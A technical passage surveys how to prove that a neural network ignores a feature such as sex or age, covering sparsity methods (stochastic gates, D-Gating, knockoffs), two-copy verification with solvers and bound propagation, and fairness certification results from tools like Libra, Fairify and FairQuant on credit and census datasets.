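Another approach multiplies each feature by a gate between 0 and 1 before it enters the network. In *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018), the gate for x_j during training is

z_j = max(0, min(1, μ_j + ε_j)),

where ε_j is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and μ_j is a number that training adjusts. The penalty is λ times the expected number of open gates. The probability that a gate is open is Φ(μ_j/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is a smooth function of μ_j, so gradient descent can minimize it, which it can't do with a plain count of features.

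After training, the method removes the noise and sets the gate to max(0, min(1, μ_j)), which is exactly zero when μ_j is zero or negative. Multiplying the column by a zero gate gives a zero column, so the certificate applies. The noise must be removed because a noisy gate with μ_j = −0.5 and σ = 0.5 would still open 16% of the time.

On artificial data, all gates ended at 0 or 1. When the signal is weak, some gates can stay between those values, and training until they settle can overfit. In that case, the paper recommends stopping early and applying a cutoff such as 0.5. A gate that stops at 0.3 falls below the cutoff, but the network still uses the feature until someone sets the gate to zero. *GRAFT* (2026), which uses these gates in a model of survival times, describes its fixed gate as the expected value of the noisy one. Taken literally, this means the fixed gate could never certify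 that a feature is ignored, because the average of a gate that sometimes opens is above zero. An auditor therefore needs to see the number that the deployed model multiplies the feature by.

D-Gating, a method by Kolb and colleagues, achieves the effect of the group lasso with ordinary gradient descent. With D = 2, it writes each column as w_j = γ_j·ω_j, a scalar times a vector, and adds the smooth penalty (λ/2)(‖ω_j‖² + γ_j²). Among all pairs with product w_j, this penalty is smallest when |γ_j| = ‖ω_j‖, where it equals the group lasso penalty λ‖w_j‖. Kolb and colleagues prove that the smooth problem and the group lasso problem have the same local minima.

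Larger values of D use more factors and penalize short columns more heavily, because the penalty on each column is λ‖w_j‖^(2/D). The penalty on a column of length 0.01 is 0.01λ when D = 2 but 0.1λ when D = 4, while a column of length 1 has a penalty of λ for either D. On the six datasets from the LassoNet comparison, averaged over five random starts, the method often did worse than LassoNet and HSIC-Lasso with D = 2, but did better than both at almost every number of features with D = 3 or 4.

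The equivalence holds at the minimum, which gradient descent only approaches. The factors shrink by a fraction at each step, as under weight decay, so their product may be tiny but nonzero when training stops. Someone then has to set it to exactly zero.

### Columns that are small but not zero

A short column can still support an approximate claim. If x_j changes by at most R, the first layer's sums move by at most ‖w_j‖·R in Euclidean length. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, and each later layer stretches a change by at most its norm, the largest factor by which its weights can lengthen any vector. So the score changes by at most

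(product of the later layers' norms) × ‖w_j‖ × R.

Suppose a network has two hidden layers, the later layers have norms 5 and 4, the feature's column has length 0.001, and the feature has a range of 10. Changing the feature moves the first hidden layer by at most 0.01, the second by at most 0.05, and the score by at most 5 × 4 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.2. This is a certificate with ε = 0.2. If an applicant's score is more than 0.2 away from the threshold, no change in x_j can alter the decision. In a model with a skip layer, such as LassoNet, the bound must also include |θ_j|·R for the direct path.

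The bound can be very loose because it doesn't account for cancellation. In the running example on the unit square, the column for x2 and the output weights both have length √2, so the bound is 2, while the true change is 0.

The length of a nonzero first-layer column doesn't show how much the network depends on that feature unless the later layers are also taken into account. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so dividing all first-layer weights and biases by 1,000 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 1,000 makes every first-layer column 1,000 times shorter without changing the function the network computes. The bound doesn't change either, because it multiplies the two layers' norms.

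Comparing columns within one network is no safer, because each hidden unit can have its own scale. The network ReLU(x1) + 1000·ReLU(0.001·x2) depends on x1 and x2 in the same way, but their columns have lengths 1 and 0.001.

Zou and Tian (2026) point out in *GRIP2* that training can lower the group penalty without changing the network's output, by shrinking the first layer and enlarging the later ones. They add an L2 penalty on the later layers to prevent this. Xu and colleagues instead add noise to the first layer's output, so that later layers can't simply amplify a weak signal. Both methods make column lengths more informative, but neither makes short columns exactly zero.

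Some designs can't produce a zero column. Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantee*, pass the first-layer weights through a softmax, which makes them positive and makes each unit's weights sum to 1. Training pushes one weight in each unit close to 1 and the others close to 0. If a unit has ten inputs and one weight exceeds each of the others by 10 before the softmax, each of the others is about 0.000045 after it. That is negligible for features scaled to a small range, as Ledent and Liu assume, but an income between 0 and 100,000 dollars could still change the unit's input by up to about 4.5.

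### Ignored by the network or irrelevant in the population

A zero column proves that a particular network ignores x_j. It can't establish the claims about the population that people often want to draw from it, such as that sex has no bearing on repayment once the other features are known, because a large enough λ sets every column to zero.

A network can also use a feature that is irrelevant to the outcome. Xu and colleagues generated 200 training examples in which the outcome depended on three of five features. With the group penalty on its first layer, their network relied on the relevant features. When they removed the penalty, it began to use the two redundant ones, and its predictions got worse. So even if someone proved that sex is irrelevant to repayment, a network trained on a limited sample might still use it.

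LassoNet's results on the Boston housing data also show that the selected features can differ from the relevant ones. Lemhadri and colleagues added 13 random noise features to the 13 real ones. Test error was lowest when the network used 13 features, 12 real and one noise. The zero columns were valid certificates that this network ignored the other 13 features, even though one of those was real.

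Dinh and Ho prove that for any δ > 0, once the sample is large enough, a two-stage method gives zero columns to exactly the irrelevant features with probability at least 1 − δ. The first stage is an ordinary group lasso. The second trains again with a separate penalty for each column, equal to a common constant divided by a power of the column's length in the first stage. If the power is 1, columns with lengths 2 and 0.01 get penalties of 0.5 and 100 times the constant. As the sample grows, the first-stage columns of irrelevant features shrink towards zero and their penalties grow without limit, while the penalties on relevant features stay bounded.

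The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The activation functions must be analytic, which includes tanh but excludes ReLU because of its kink at zero.
- A network of the same architecture, plus random noise, must have generated the data.
- The features must have a positive, continuous density on a bounded region. This rules out perfect correlation, and also yes-or-no features such as sex.
- Training must find the best possible weights, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee.
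- The second penalty must not shrink too fast as the sample grows, and the permitted rate depends on a constant of the loss surface that is hard to compute.

The theorem also doesn't give a sufficient sample size. An earlier version, in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020), covers only tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant units.

The first condition also matters for certification, because two analytic functions that agree on any small region agree everywhere. So a tanh network that ignores a feature on one box with nonzero volume ignores it on every box. This is false for ReLU networks, as the running example shows.

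*A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Li and colleagues, December 2025) describes a way to find the relevant features for a ReLU network without training one. If the features are independent standard normal variables, the method averages y·(xxᵀ − I) over the data, where y is the outcome, x is the vector of features and I is the identity matrix. By a formula due to Charles Stein, the expected value of this matrix has only zeros in the row and column of an irrelevant feature. For example, if y = x1², the diagonal entry for x1 is the expected value of x1²(x1² − 1), which is 2, and the diagonal entry for x2 is 0. The method computes the matrix's leading eigenvectors and keeps the features with large entries in them.

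With p features, the method needs on the order of p² examples, or about a million for 1,000 features. An initial screening step reduces this to the order of s·log p, where s is the number of relevant features. The guarantee requires Gaussian features and a condition on the average curvature of the function. The curvature condition excludes some simple functions. If y = x1, the average of x1(x1² − 1) is 0, so the method misses x1 even though it completely determines y. Since the method never involves a trained network, its results can't certify one.

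### Knockoffs

Knockoffs limit the share of irrelevant features among those a method selects. For each feature, the analyst creates a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about the outcome. The analyst trains the network on the originals and copies together. If a feature is irrelevant, its copy is as likely as the original to end up with the longer column.

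Let W_j be the score of feature j minus the score of its copy. For irrelevant features, W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the analyst can use the number of strongly negative values to estimate how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. Suppose 40 features have W_j above a cutoff t and 3 have W_j below −t. The standard estimate of the share of false discoveries is (1 + 3)/40 = 10%. The analyst picks the lowest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below the target.

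GRIP2 scores each feature by the length of its column, averaged over many strengths and shapes of the group penalty within one training run. Zou and Tian used it to look for HIV mutations that make the virus resistant to each of seven drugs, with a target of 5% false discoveries. Averaged over the drugs and 50 runs for each, GRIP2 found 22.2% of the mutations on a list that virologists had compiled, and 4.3% of its selections were not on the list. A linear method found 19.1%, with 3.7% false discoveries, and DeepPINK, an older network-based method, selected nothing.

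Knockoffs control the wrong kind of error for showing that a feature is irrelevant, because the 5% limit applies to features that the method calls relevant. GRIP2 missed almost 78% of the known mutations, so its failure to select a feature is very weak evidence that the feature doesn't matter. DeepPINK met the 5% target because it selected no features. The guarantee also depends on good copies of the features, which are hard to make when the features' joint distribution is unknown.

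### Arbitrary choices among correlated features

When two features carry nearly the same information, a sparsity penalty may drop either one. Suppose x1 and x2 are equal throughout the training data and the outcome is x1. A linear model a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2 fits perfectly for every a, and the L1 penalty is the same for every a between 0 and 1, so neither the data nor the penalty determines the split within that range. A penalty on the square root of each weight's absolute value does favour a single feature, since it is 1 when one feature has all the weight and 2 × √0.5 ≈ 1.41 when the weight is split evenly. But the penalty is the same whichever feature has the weight.

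With real data, small chance differences determine which of several correlated features a model selects. Zou and Tian note that the choice can also depend on the strength of the penalty, and that averaging over several random starts doesn't reliably help. In the HIV experiment, the sets of mutations that GRIP2 selected in two different runs overlapped by 53% on average (the number of shared mutations divided by the number in either set). Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect in diabetes and house-price data, where the linear lasso and their own model emphasized different features from the same correlated groups.

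A lender could train the same model twice and get a zero column for sex in only one run. A certificate that this network ignores the sex input would be valid, even if the network got the same information from a proxy. It would not be evidence that sex is irrelevant to repayment, because the other run kept that input.

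## Proofs that compare two copies of a network

The running example, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2), ignores x2 on the unit square even though its first-layer weight column for x2 is (1, 1). Certifying a network like this requires reasoning about the function it computes, which a verifier can often do automatically.

Most verifiers search for a single bad input, such as one with a score above 3. Independence is a claim about pairs of inputs, such as the two applicants for 15,000 who differ only in age. Boetius and Leue contrast this with robustness around a known input, where the label to preserve is already known, so one run of the network can expose a failure. They use the term hyperproperty for a claim that relates several runs of the same network.

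### Joining the copies

The standard trick, self-composition, is to place two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one larger network. Both copies have the same weights, but one receives x and the other x′. A verifier then searches for a solution to these constraints:

- x and x′ are in the domain D.
- x_i = x′_i for every feature except x_j.
- x_j and x′_j can each take any value in the feature's range.
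- f(x) > f(x′).

If there is no solution, f ignores x_j on D. Any solution is a counterexample. Searching for f(x) < f(x′) as well is unnecessary, because swapping the copies turns one case into the other. For a decision with threshold t, the last constraint becomes f(x) > t and f(x′) ≤ t.

Boetius and Leue show how to express the two-copy check for a verifier that has no built-in support for comparing pairs of inputs. They add a small hand-built network before the copies, which takes the shared features and produces the inputs for all copies. A second one after the copies combines their outputs into a single number that is non-negative exactly when the claim holds. For a score with tolerance ε, that number is ε − |f(x) − f(x′)|, which ReLUs can compute because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). A categorical feature with five values needs five copies, one per value, and the final network checks that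 they all give the same label.

Boetius and Leue did not run experiments, but Kim and colleagues tried the idea with α-β-CROWN, a leading robustness verifier. They merged two copies of a network, one for each protected group, and the verifier found counterexamples within seconds. The verifier stops at the first counterexample, so a lender can't learn from it whether the network fails for one applicant in a million or for half of them.

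Joining the copies doubles the number of hidden units. The check is also coNP-complete, so none of the methods below is fast on every network.

### Exact encodings for solvers

Albarghouthi divides verification into constraint-based methods, which are complete, and abstraction-based methods, which are approximate. A constraint-based method describes the network exactly. It encodes each weighted sum as a linear equation. For each ReLU with input z and output y, it requires that either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0.

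Some solvers accept this choice directly. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses one such solver, Marabou, for two-copy checks. Marabou assigns a value to every unit and keeps adjusting the values to repair violated equations or ReLUs. Fairify also relies on an exact solver, and Kim and colleagues found that it could certify only networks with up to about 100 hidden units.

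If repairs aren't enough, the solver has to try cases. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes branch and bound, the search that most modern verifiers use. The verifier picks one ReLU and splits the problem in two, with the ReLU on in one subproblem and off in the other. It computes bounds for each subproblem, closes those whose bounds rule out a counterexample, and splits the others again. If every branch closes, no counterexample exists.

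Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

The constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The program can then maximize f(x) − f(x′). A maximum of 0 proves independence. If the maximum is 0.2, then 0.2 is the smallest ε for which the approximate claim holds. The program can also restrict some inputs to whole numbers, which rules out counterexamples such as an applicant whose sex is coded as 0.5.

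On the unit square, the running example needs no choices at all. The four hidden units of the two copies receive x1 + x2, x2, x1 + x2′ and x2′, none of which can be negative. Every ReLU is therefore on, and the objective is

((x1 + x2) − x2) − ((x1 + x2′) − x2′) = 0.

On the larger box, where x2 can go down to −1, each copy has three possible cases. The score is x1 if both units are on, x1 + x2 if only the first is on, and 0 if both are off. The solver can pair the first case in one copy with the last in the other. With x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x2′ = −1, the scores are 1 and 0. This pair is a counterexample, and no other pair has a larger difference.

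### Interval and linear bounds

Working through the cases can take exponential time, so verifiers start with bounds that are quick to compute. Interval analysis finds a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value, one layer at a time.

Suppose x2 can only be 0 or 1, and x1 is anywhere between 0 and 1. In the copy with x2 = 0, the first hidden unit of the running example is between 0 and 1 and the second is 0, so the score is between 0 and 1. In the copy with x2 = 1, the first unit is between 1 and 2 and the second is 1, so the score is also between 0 and 1. Both score intervals are as tight as possible, but they only show that the scores differ by at most 1. A difference of 1 would require x1 to be 1 in one copy and 0 in the other, which the intervals don't rule out because they don't include the constraint that x1 is the same in both copies.

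Linear bound propagation solves this problem by bounding each unit with a formula instead of a number. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, note that methods of this kind, such as DeepPoly, can prove properties that intervals can't, but need much more computation and memory. In the running example, the verifier first determines that both ReLUs are always active on the unit square. It can then write the first unit as x1 + x2 and the second as x2, so the score is x1 in both copies. The difference is exactly 0 for every pair of values of x2, not only for 0 and 1.

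If a ReLU can be on or off, no single linear formula is exact. For z between l < 0 and u > 0, the output satisfies

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. With l = −1 and u = 1.8, the upper bound at z = 0 is 0.64, though the true output is 0. Such errors can add up over many units and layers.

One can also bound the difference between the copies directly, as the bound for short columns in the previous section does. For ReLU(x1 + 0.001·x2) on the unit square, bounding each copy's output separately allows a difference of up to 1.001, while the direct bound is 0.001. Boetius and Leue list techniques that use such links between copies as a promising way to speed up the check.

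### Splitting when the bounds are too loose

A verifier with inconclusive bounds can split either the domain or the states of the ReLUs. These are not equivalent, as the four-unit network from the previous section shows:

f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2).

The network outputs x1 everywhere, but when both features range from −1 to 1, any of its ReLUs can be on or off. However many times the verifier halves these ranges, the line x1 + x2 = 0 still passes through some of the resulting boxes, and in those boxes the first two ReLUs remain undecided. Each split tightens the bounds, so the verifier can certify any positive ε, but never ε = 0.

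Splitting on the ReLUs does prove that the two copies always have the same score. Each copy has four cases, depending on the signs of x1 + x2 and x2, and the score is x1 in each. The two copies together have 16 combinations, and their scores differ by 0 in all of them.

Splitting a domain produces many similar problems, and Elsaleh and colleagues save work by recording which combinations of ReLU states are impossible. In the running example with x1 between 0 and 1, the second unit can't be on while the first is off, because x1 + x2 can't be negative when x2 is positive. This remains true on every smaller box, so the verifier doesn't need to test it again. Adding the technique to Marabou made three kinds of repeated verification up to 1.9 times faster.

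### Libra: partition forward, then analyze backward

Libra, the tool by Urban and colleagues, computes which inputs receive each label and then checks whether the protected feature could have made the difference, without building a joined network. For the lender that refuses only people over 60 who request more than 10,000, deleting age from the description of each group leaves refusals at amounts above 10,000 and approvals at any amount. Age matters where the two overlap, which is at amounts above 10,000.

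For a real network, finding the inputs for each label could mean examining every combination of ReLU states. Libra limits this work with two settings: U, the number of undecided ReLUs it tolerates, and L, the smallest width to which it will cut a feature's range. It works as follows:

1. Start with the whole domain as one box and use cheap forward bounds to find which ReLUs are always on or always off.
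2. If only one label is possible in the box, certify it. If at most U ReLUs are undecided, save the box for the backward analysis. Otherwise, halve the range of an unprotected feature and return to step 1 with both halves. Set aside any box that is already too narrow to halve.
3. Group the saved boxes whose fixed ReLUs are compatible, so that one backward analysis can serve the whole group.
4. For each group and each label, work backward from the output to find the inputs that receive the label, trying both states only for the undecided ReLUs.
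5. In each box, delete the protected feature from these sets and look for overlaps between labels. If there are none, certify the box.

Libra never splits on the protected feature. A box with only young applicants couldn't reveal that the network treats older ones differently.

Urban and colleagues work through a credit network with four hidden units. Over the whole domain, no ReLU has a fixed state. Amounts from 0 to 0.5 fix three ReLUs and amounts from 0.5 to 0.75 fix two. Both boxes leave at most U = 2 ReLUs unfixed, so they go on to the backward analysis. Amounts above 0.75 fix none, and Libra sets that box aside because it has reached the minimum width, L = 0.25. The other two boxes share two fixed ReLUs, which leaves 4 combinations to explore instead of 16. The analysis certifies the first box and finds that age matters in the second for amounts of 0.54 and above.

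The boxes don't depend on each other, so many processors can work on them at once. A user with more time can raise U or lower L and resume with the boxes that Libra set aside. The backward analysis is exact for ReLU networks because it keeps a separate set of linear inequalities for each combination of states. But the reported percentage of affected inputs can be too high, because Libra measures each affected region by the size of a box drawn around it.

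### FairQuant: one pass per group

FairQuant, a tool by Kim and colleagues, runs linear bound propagation once for each value of the protected feature and compares the resulting labels. If both groups' scores are certainly above the threshold, or both certainly below it, the tool certifies the region. If one is certainly above and the other certainly below, the feature changes the decision for everyone in the region. Otherwise, the region is undecided and the tool splits it.

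The toy hiring network from the first section has two hidden units and gives a positive answer when its score is above 0. Its first unit is always on. For women, the second unit receives −0.2 times the interview score plus 0.4 times the years of experience. This sum is between −1 and 1.8, so the unit's ReLU needs the approximate bounds above. The final score is between −0.2 and 2.64 for women and between −0.8 and 2.37 for men. Both ranges include 0, so the result is undecided.

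FairQuant chooses which feature to split by estimating how strongly each one can affect the score and multiplying this by the feature's range. The interview score gets 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and experience gets 0.24 × 5 = 1.2, so the tool splits on the interview score. For interview scores of 4 and 5, the bounds are 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.0 to 2.36 for men. Everyone in this region gets a positive answer, so the tool certifies the region.

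FairQuant compares labels and doesn't use the fact that the two groups share their other features. It therefore can't certify any region that contains both approved and refused applicants, even if the network ignores the protected feature. In the running example on the unit square, with approval for scores above 0.3, each time FairQuant halves the range of x1, it certifies everything except the piece that contains 0.3. After 20 halvings, the undecided piece is about a millionth of the domain.

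That is negligible with one unprotected feature, but not with many. Kim and colleagues stop after 20 halvings, which is fewer than two per feature for a network with 13 inputs. The border between approval and refusal can then run through a large share of the regions. From the 15th halving on, the tool also tests up to ten random applicants in each undecided region. If it finds a counterexample, it stops splitting and counts the whole region as undecided. A large undecided share therefore doesn't mean the network often uses the feature.

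### Proofs for confident decisions only

Athavale and colleagues prove a weaker claim: if the network is confident about an input, changing the protected feature doesn't change the label. Confidence is the largest output of softmax, a function that converts the scores z_1, …, z_n for n labels into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_n)).

The verifier searches for a pair where the first input has confidence above κ and the second has a different label. Either input can come first, so the certificate covers every pair in which at least one input has confidence above κ.

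Marabou only handles functions made of straight pieces, so softmax has to be approximated in two steps. Let m be the score of the top label minus the next-highest score, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) be the sigmoid function. Then the confidence satisfies

σ(m − log(n − 1)) ≤ confidence ≤ σ(m).

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, m is 1, the bounds are 0.58 and 0.73, and the true confidence is 0.67. (The paper's formula for the lower bound adds log(n − 1) instead of subtracting it, which would place the lower bound above the upper one.) The second step replaces σ with 35 straight segments that stay within δ = 0.005 of it.

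To certify the real network above confidence κ, one has to certify the approximate network above κ − b, where

b = (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ.

The value of b is 0.01 with two labels, 0.18 with three and 0.51 with ten, so the method is best suited to yes-or-no decisions. The theorem also requires the approximate confidence to be above 0.5. A binary search over κ can find the lowest confidence level at which the claim holds.

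Athavale and colleagues argue that without a confidence threshold, only a network that gives everyone the same label could pass. This is true if the unprotected features can also differ slightly, because some pairs will then fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary, but not if those features must match exactly, as the running example shows. A lender with a certificate for confidence above 0.9 could still use sex to decide borderline cases, where a small influence is most likely to change the decision. With two labels, confidence is never below 0.5, so a proof at that level covers everyone except near-ties.

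The formal definition also has a gap when someone lists several protected attributes at once, because it only compares people who differ in all of them. Suppose sex and race are each coded 0 or 1, and a network approves exactly the applicants whose two codes are equal. Changing either code alone always changes the decision, but the network passes because changing both never does. Checking each attribute separately, as the experiments do, avoids this problem.

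### Certificates around one input

Some tools certify that features don't matter for one particular input. VeriX (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) needs only one copy of the network to do this, because the prediction for the input x is already known. It applies the one-feature-at-a-time procedure for sufficient sets to x, and clears a feature if a verifier proves that this feature and all those already cleared can change together, each by up to ε, without changing the prediction. The remaining features form the explanation.

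In an example with nine features, VeriX goes through them in order, keeping features 4, 5 and 8 and clearing the other six. As long as the three kept features hold their values, the cleared ones can vary by up to ε in any combination.

In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) note that the result can depend heavily on the order of the features. They also describe an exception to the hardness of finding the smallest set. For networks that add up a separate score for each feature, the number of verifier calls needed grows only linearly with the number of features.

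A feature certified as irrelevant for some inputs may still affect the output for others, or for changes larger than ε. Certifying individual applicants proves that the network ignores a feature across a continuous domain only if the certified regions around those applicants cover the whole domain.

A feature that VeriX keeps is more informative than one it discards. When the verifier rejects feature 4, it returns an input m with a different prediction, in which features 1 to 4 may all have changed. If feature 4 is restored to its original value, only features 1 to 3 can differ from x, and the verifier has already proved that changing those can't change the prediction. So m and the restored input differ only in feature 4 but receive different labels, which is a counterexample to independence. A local method can therefore prove that a network uses a feature, but not that it ignores the feature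 everywhere.

### What a proof rests on

A proof applies only to the stated domain, so a proof for ages 18 to 90 does not cover a 95-year-old. It also applies only to the function the verifier received, so the two-copy check must include any step that computes an age band from age. Otherwise, the band will stay fixed while age changes.

Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic. In the running example, with x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 0, a computer using standard double precision returns a score of 0.1. With x2 = 0.7, it rounds 0.1 + 0.7 to slightly less than 0.8 and returns about 0.09999999999999998. If the lender approves scores of at least 0.1, changing x2 changes the decision, even though the proof for real numbers is correct. Urban and colleagues note that a guarantee for floating-point networks would require bounds that account for rounding. A lender could also certify that every score is further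 from the threshold than the largest possible rounding error, but this fails for applicants right at the threshold.

The verifier must also be correct, because users usually have to trust its answer that no solution exists. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in an existing robustness certifier. That certifier multiplied bounds for the individual layers, much like the bound for short columns in the previous section, rather than comparing two copies of the network.

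The first flaw was a bug in how the certifier computed these bounds for small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. This rescaling has no meaningful effect on the network's sensitivity, but the certifier reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust to changes of size up to 1.58. For 8,682 of the images certified as robust, the researchers found a change within that limit that altered the label.

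The second flaw made the certifier approve any input whose output scores were all equal, no matter how large a change it was supposed to withstand. An attacker with access to the weights could search for such inputs. The third flaw was that floating-point rounding could reduce the computed sensitivity of a network with tiny weights to exactly 0.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language for writing programs with machine-checked proofs. Their version calculates with exact fractions, which removes the rounding problem from the certifier, though they note that some floating-point issues remain. An auditor who relies on a two-copy proof should at least find out whether its guarantee covers the program that ran or only the mathematics behind it.

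### The size of networks that verifiers can handle

Two-copy proofs have mostly covered small networks. Athavale and colleagues used networks with up to 50 hidden units, and one of their proofs took almost three hours. Urban and colleagues analyzed credit networks with 20 hidden units and 17 inputs, and the slowest run took almost 17 hours. FairQuant is much faster, needing 101 seconds for a network with 10,000 hidden units, on which Fairify ran out of memory.

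However, the number of hidden units does not reliably predict how hard a network is to certify. The 10,000-unit network had only six inputs. FairQuant took eight minutes on a census network with 200 hidden units because it had 13 inputs, and more inputs usually mean more regions to split.

Bound propagation for a single copy now runs on far larger networks. In November 2026, Singh and colleagues introduced Scepter, which prepares much of the computation in advance for a given architecture. It ran DeepPoly on two image classifiers, ResNet50 with 2.94 million neurons and VGG-16 with 13.6 million. No competing DeepPoly implementation completed a network with more than about 968,000 neurons. A completed run only computes bounds, and these may be too loose to prove anything. A two-copy check would also double the network and let the protected feature vary over its whole range.

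Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are even harder to certify. Their layers multiply computed values together and apply softmax, and the exact encodings for ReLU don't cover these operations. Bound propagation can in principle handle any operation with known bounds, and Boetius and Leue note that α-β-CROWN already accepts general networks of operations. But the experiments by Urban, Kim, Athavale and their colleagues all use fully connected ReLU networks trained on tables of personal data.

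For a language model, even the domain is hard to define. A claim that the model ignores the name in a prompt would have to cover every possible name and surrounding text. Names can also differ in token length, so replacing one can shift the position of every token after it.

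## What proofs have found in models that receive protected attributes

Most published proofs concern small networks trained on four public datasets. German Credit contains credit risk ratings for 1,000 people, and Adult Census records whether each of 32,561 Americans earns over $50,000 a year. Bank Marketing records whether 45,000 clients of a Portuguese bank signed up for a term deposit. COMPAS covers the reoffending risk of several thousand offenders. Researchers gave the networks a protected attribute such as age, sex or race and used a verifier to check whether it ever changes the decision.

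Across the full input domain, verifiers have almost always found some inputs for which changing the protected attribute changes the network's output. For many of the same networks, they have also proved that the attribute makes no difference over most of the domain.

### Networks trained on balanced data

Urban and colleagues used Libra to test whether a network ignores a protected feature when its training data give it no reason to use that feature. From a dataset, they kept only the largest group of people who shared one value of the feature, and removed duplicate and inconsistent records. They then copied the group once for every other value. For example, 500 white people would become 1,500 people, with the same 500 records for each of three races. In such data, two people who differ only in race always have the same outcome.

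The researchers trained eight networks, each with 20 hidden units, on a version of the German Credit dataset balanced by age, and trained others on a biased version for comparison. To create the biased version, they gave bad credit ratings to randomly chosen people aged 60 or over who had requested more than €1,000, until 20% of the records had a counterpart that differed only in age and outcome.

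For requests above €1,000, age could change the decisions of the eight networks trained on balanced data for a median of 6.72% of all inputs, with a range of 2.21% to 14.96%. For networks trained on biased data, the median was 23.41%. For smaller requests, the medians were 0.19% with balanced data and 0.45% with biased data, but these requests make up just 4% of all inputs. As a percentage of the inputs in each size group, the medians for balanced data were 4.75% for smaller requests and 7% for larger ones.

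Urban and colleagues attribute this dependence to training itself, because the training data are a small sample of the possible inputs and the network can go wrong on the rest. Suppose the balanced data contain only requests for 5,000, all approved, and for 20,000, all refused. A network that refuses older applicants who request more than 11,000 and younger ones who request more than 13,000 decides requests for 12,000 by age. Training on these data doesn't correct this, because the network gets every record right. Training also starts from random weights, so age usually has some influence from the beginning.

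A useful comparison for the 7% figure is the effect of a feature that a model is supposed to use. Urban and colleagues also trained networks on COMPAS data balanced by race and asked whether the number of prior offences could change the predicted risk level of white people. It could for a median of only 17.7% of that group's inputs, even though prior offences have an obvious bearing on the outcome.

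Libra covers less of the domain as networks grow. On Adult Census, with a 13-hour limit, it analyzed 99.9% of the domain for a network with 20 hidden units, 61% for one with 80 and 24% for one with 320. With 1,280 units, it ran out of time. For the 320-unit network, it covered only boxes in which everyone receives the same label, which are the easiest to certify.

The size of the input domain affected Libra's analysis more than the size of the network. When the analysis was limited to white, single, blue-collar workers in the private sector aged 53 or under, Libra covered over 99.9% of that group's inputs for all four networks, taking about seven minutes for the network with 1,280 units.

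### Fairify: counterexamples but no complete certificate

*Fairify* covers 25 networks with up to 300 hidden units. Sixteen came from notebooks on Kaggle, a data-science website, and the rest from earlier research. Given 30 hours per network, an exact solver on its own settled only one of the 25. The Fairify tool therefore splits the input domain into 201, 510 or 16,000 boxes, depending on the dataset. For each box, it removes the hidden units that are always off there, then runs the solver on the smaller network.

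Within 30 minutes per network, Fairify found counterexamples in 19 of the 25 networks. It left the other six unresolved and certified none on the full domain. With an hour per network and smaller boxes, it found counterexamples in three of those six, for a total of 22.

An unresolved result is not evidence of independence. AC4, an income network, was one of the six. The solver attempted only eight of its 16,000 boxes in the first run and settled none, but it found counterexamples in 15 boxes in the second run.

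Networks that fail on the full domain can also differ greatly in how many boxes can be certified. For the credit network GC4, Fairify certified that sex makes no difference in 199 of 201 boxes and found counterexamples in the other two. For GC3, it certified six boxes and found counterexamples in 195. Neither network ignores sex, but the difference between them would probably matter to a lender. Even the count of 195 is hard to interpret, because one counterexample doesn't show whether sex makes a difference for the other people in its box.

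Some boxes are certified only for a reduced version of the network. If the solver ran out of time on a box, Fairify also removed hidden units that had stayed off in simulations but might switch on for other inputs. *Fairify* suggests deploying the reduced network, but a lender that keeps the original has no certificate for those boxes.

### FairQuant: how much of the domain is certified

Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant on the same 25 networks and on seven more they trained on COMPAS. They found counterexamples in all 32. The table gives the range of results for each dataset. "Dependent" is the share of the domain for which FairQuant proved that the attribute changes the decision.

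| Dataset and attribute | Networks | Hidden units | Certified | Dependent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing, age | 8 | 18–300 | 83.7–96.4% | 0% | 3.6–16.3% |
| German Credit, age | 5 | 9–124 | 32.7–99.8% | 0% | 0.2–67.3% |
| Adult Census, sex | 12 | 10–200 | 19.1–91.1% | 0% | 8.9–80.9% |
| COMPAS, race | 7 | 24–10,000 | 97.3–98.2% | 1.8–2.7% | 0% |

The credit network GC-5 has the highest certified share, with its decision proven to ignore age on 99.80% of the domain. It also has nine counterexamples, all in the remaining 0.2%. Any one of them is enough to refute the claim that the decision ignores age on the whole domain.

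This also explains why α-β-CROWN found counterexamples but no certificates when Kim and colleagues gave it two merged copies of a network. They tried to certify the whole domain at once, which a single counterexample makes impossible, so better bounds would not have helped. Running the verifier on smaller boxes might have certified some of them, since some boxes contain no counterexamples.

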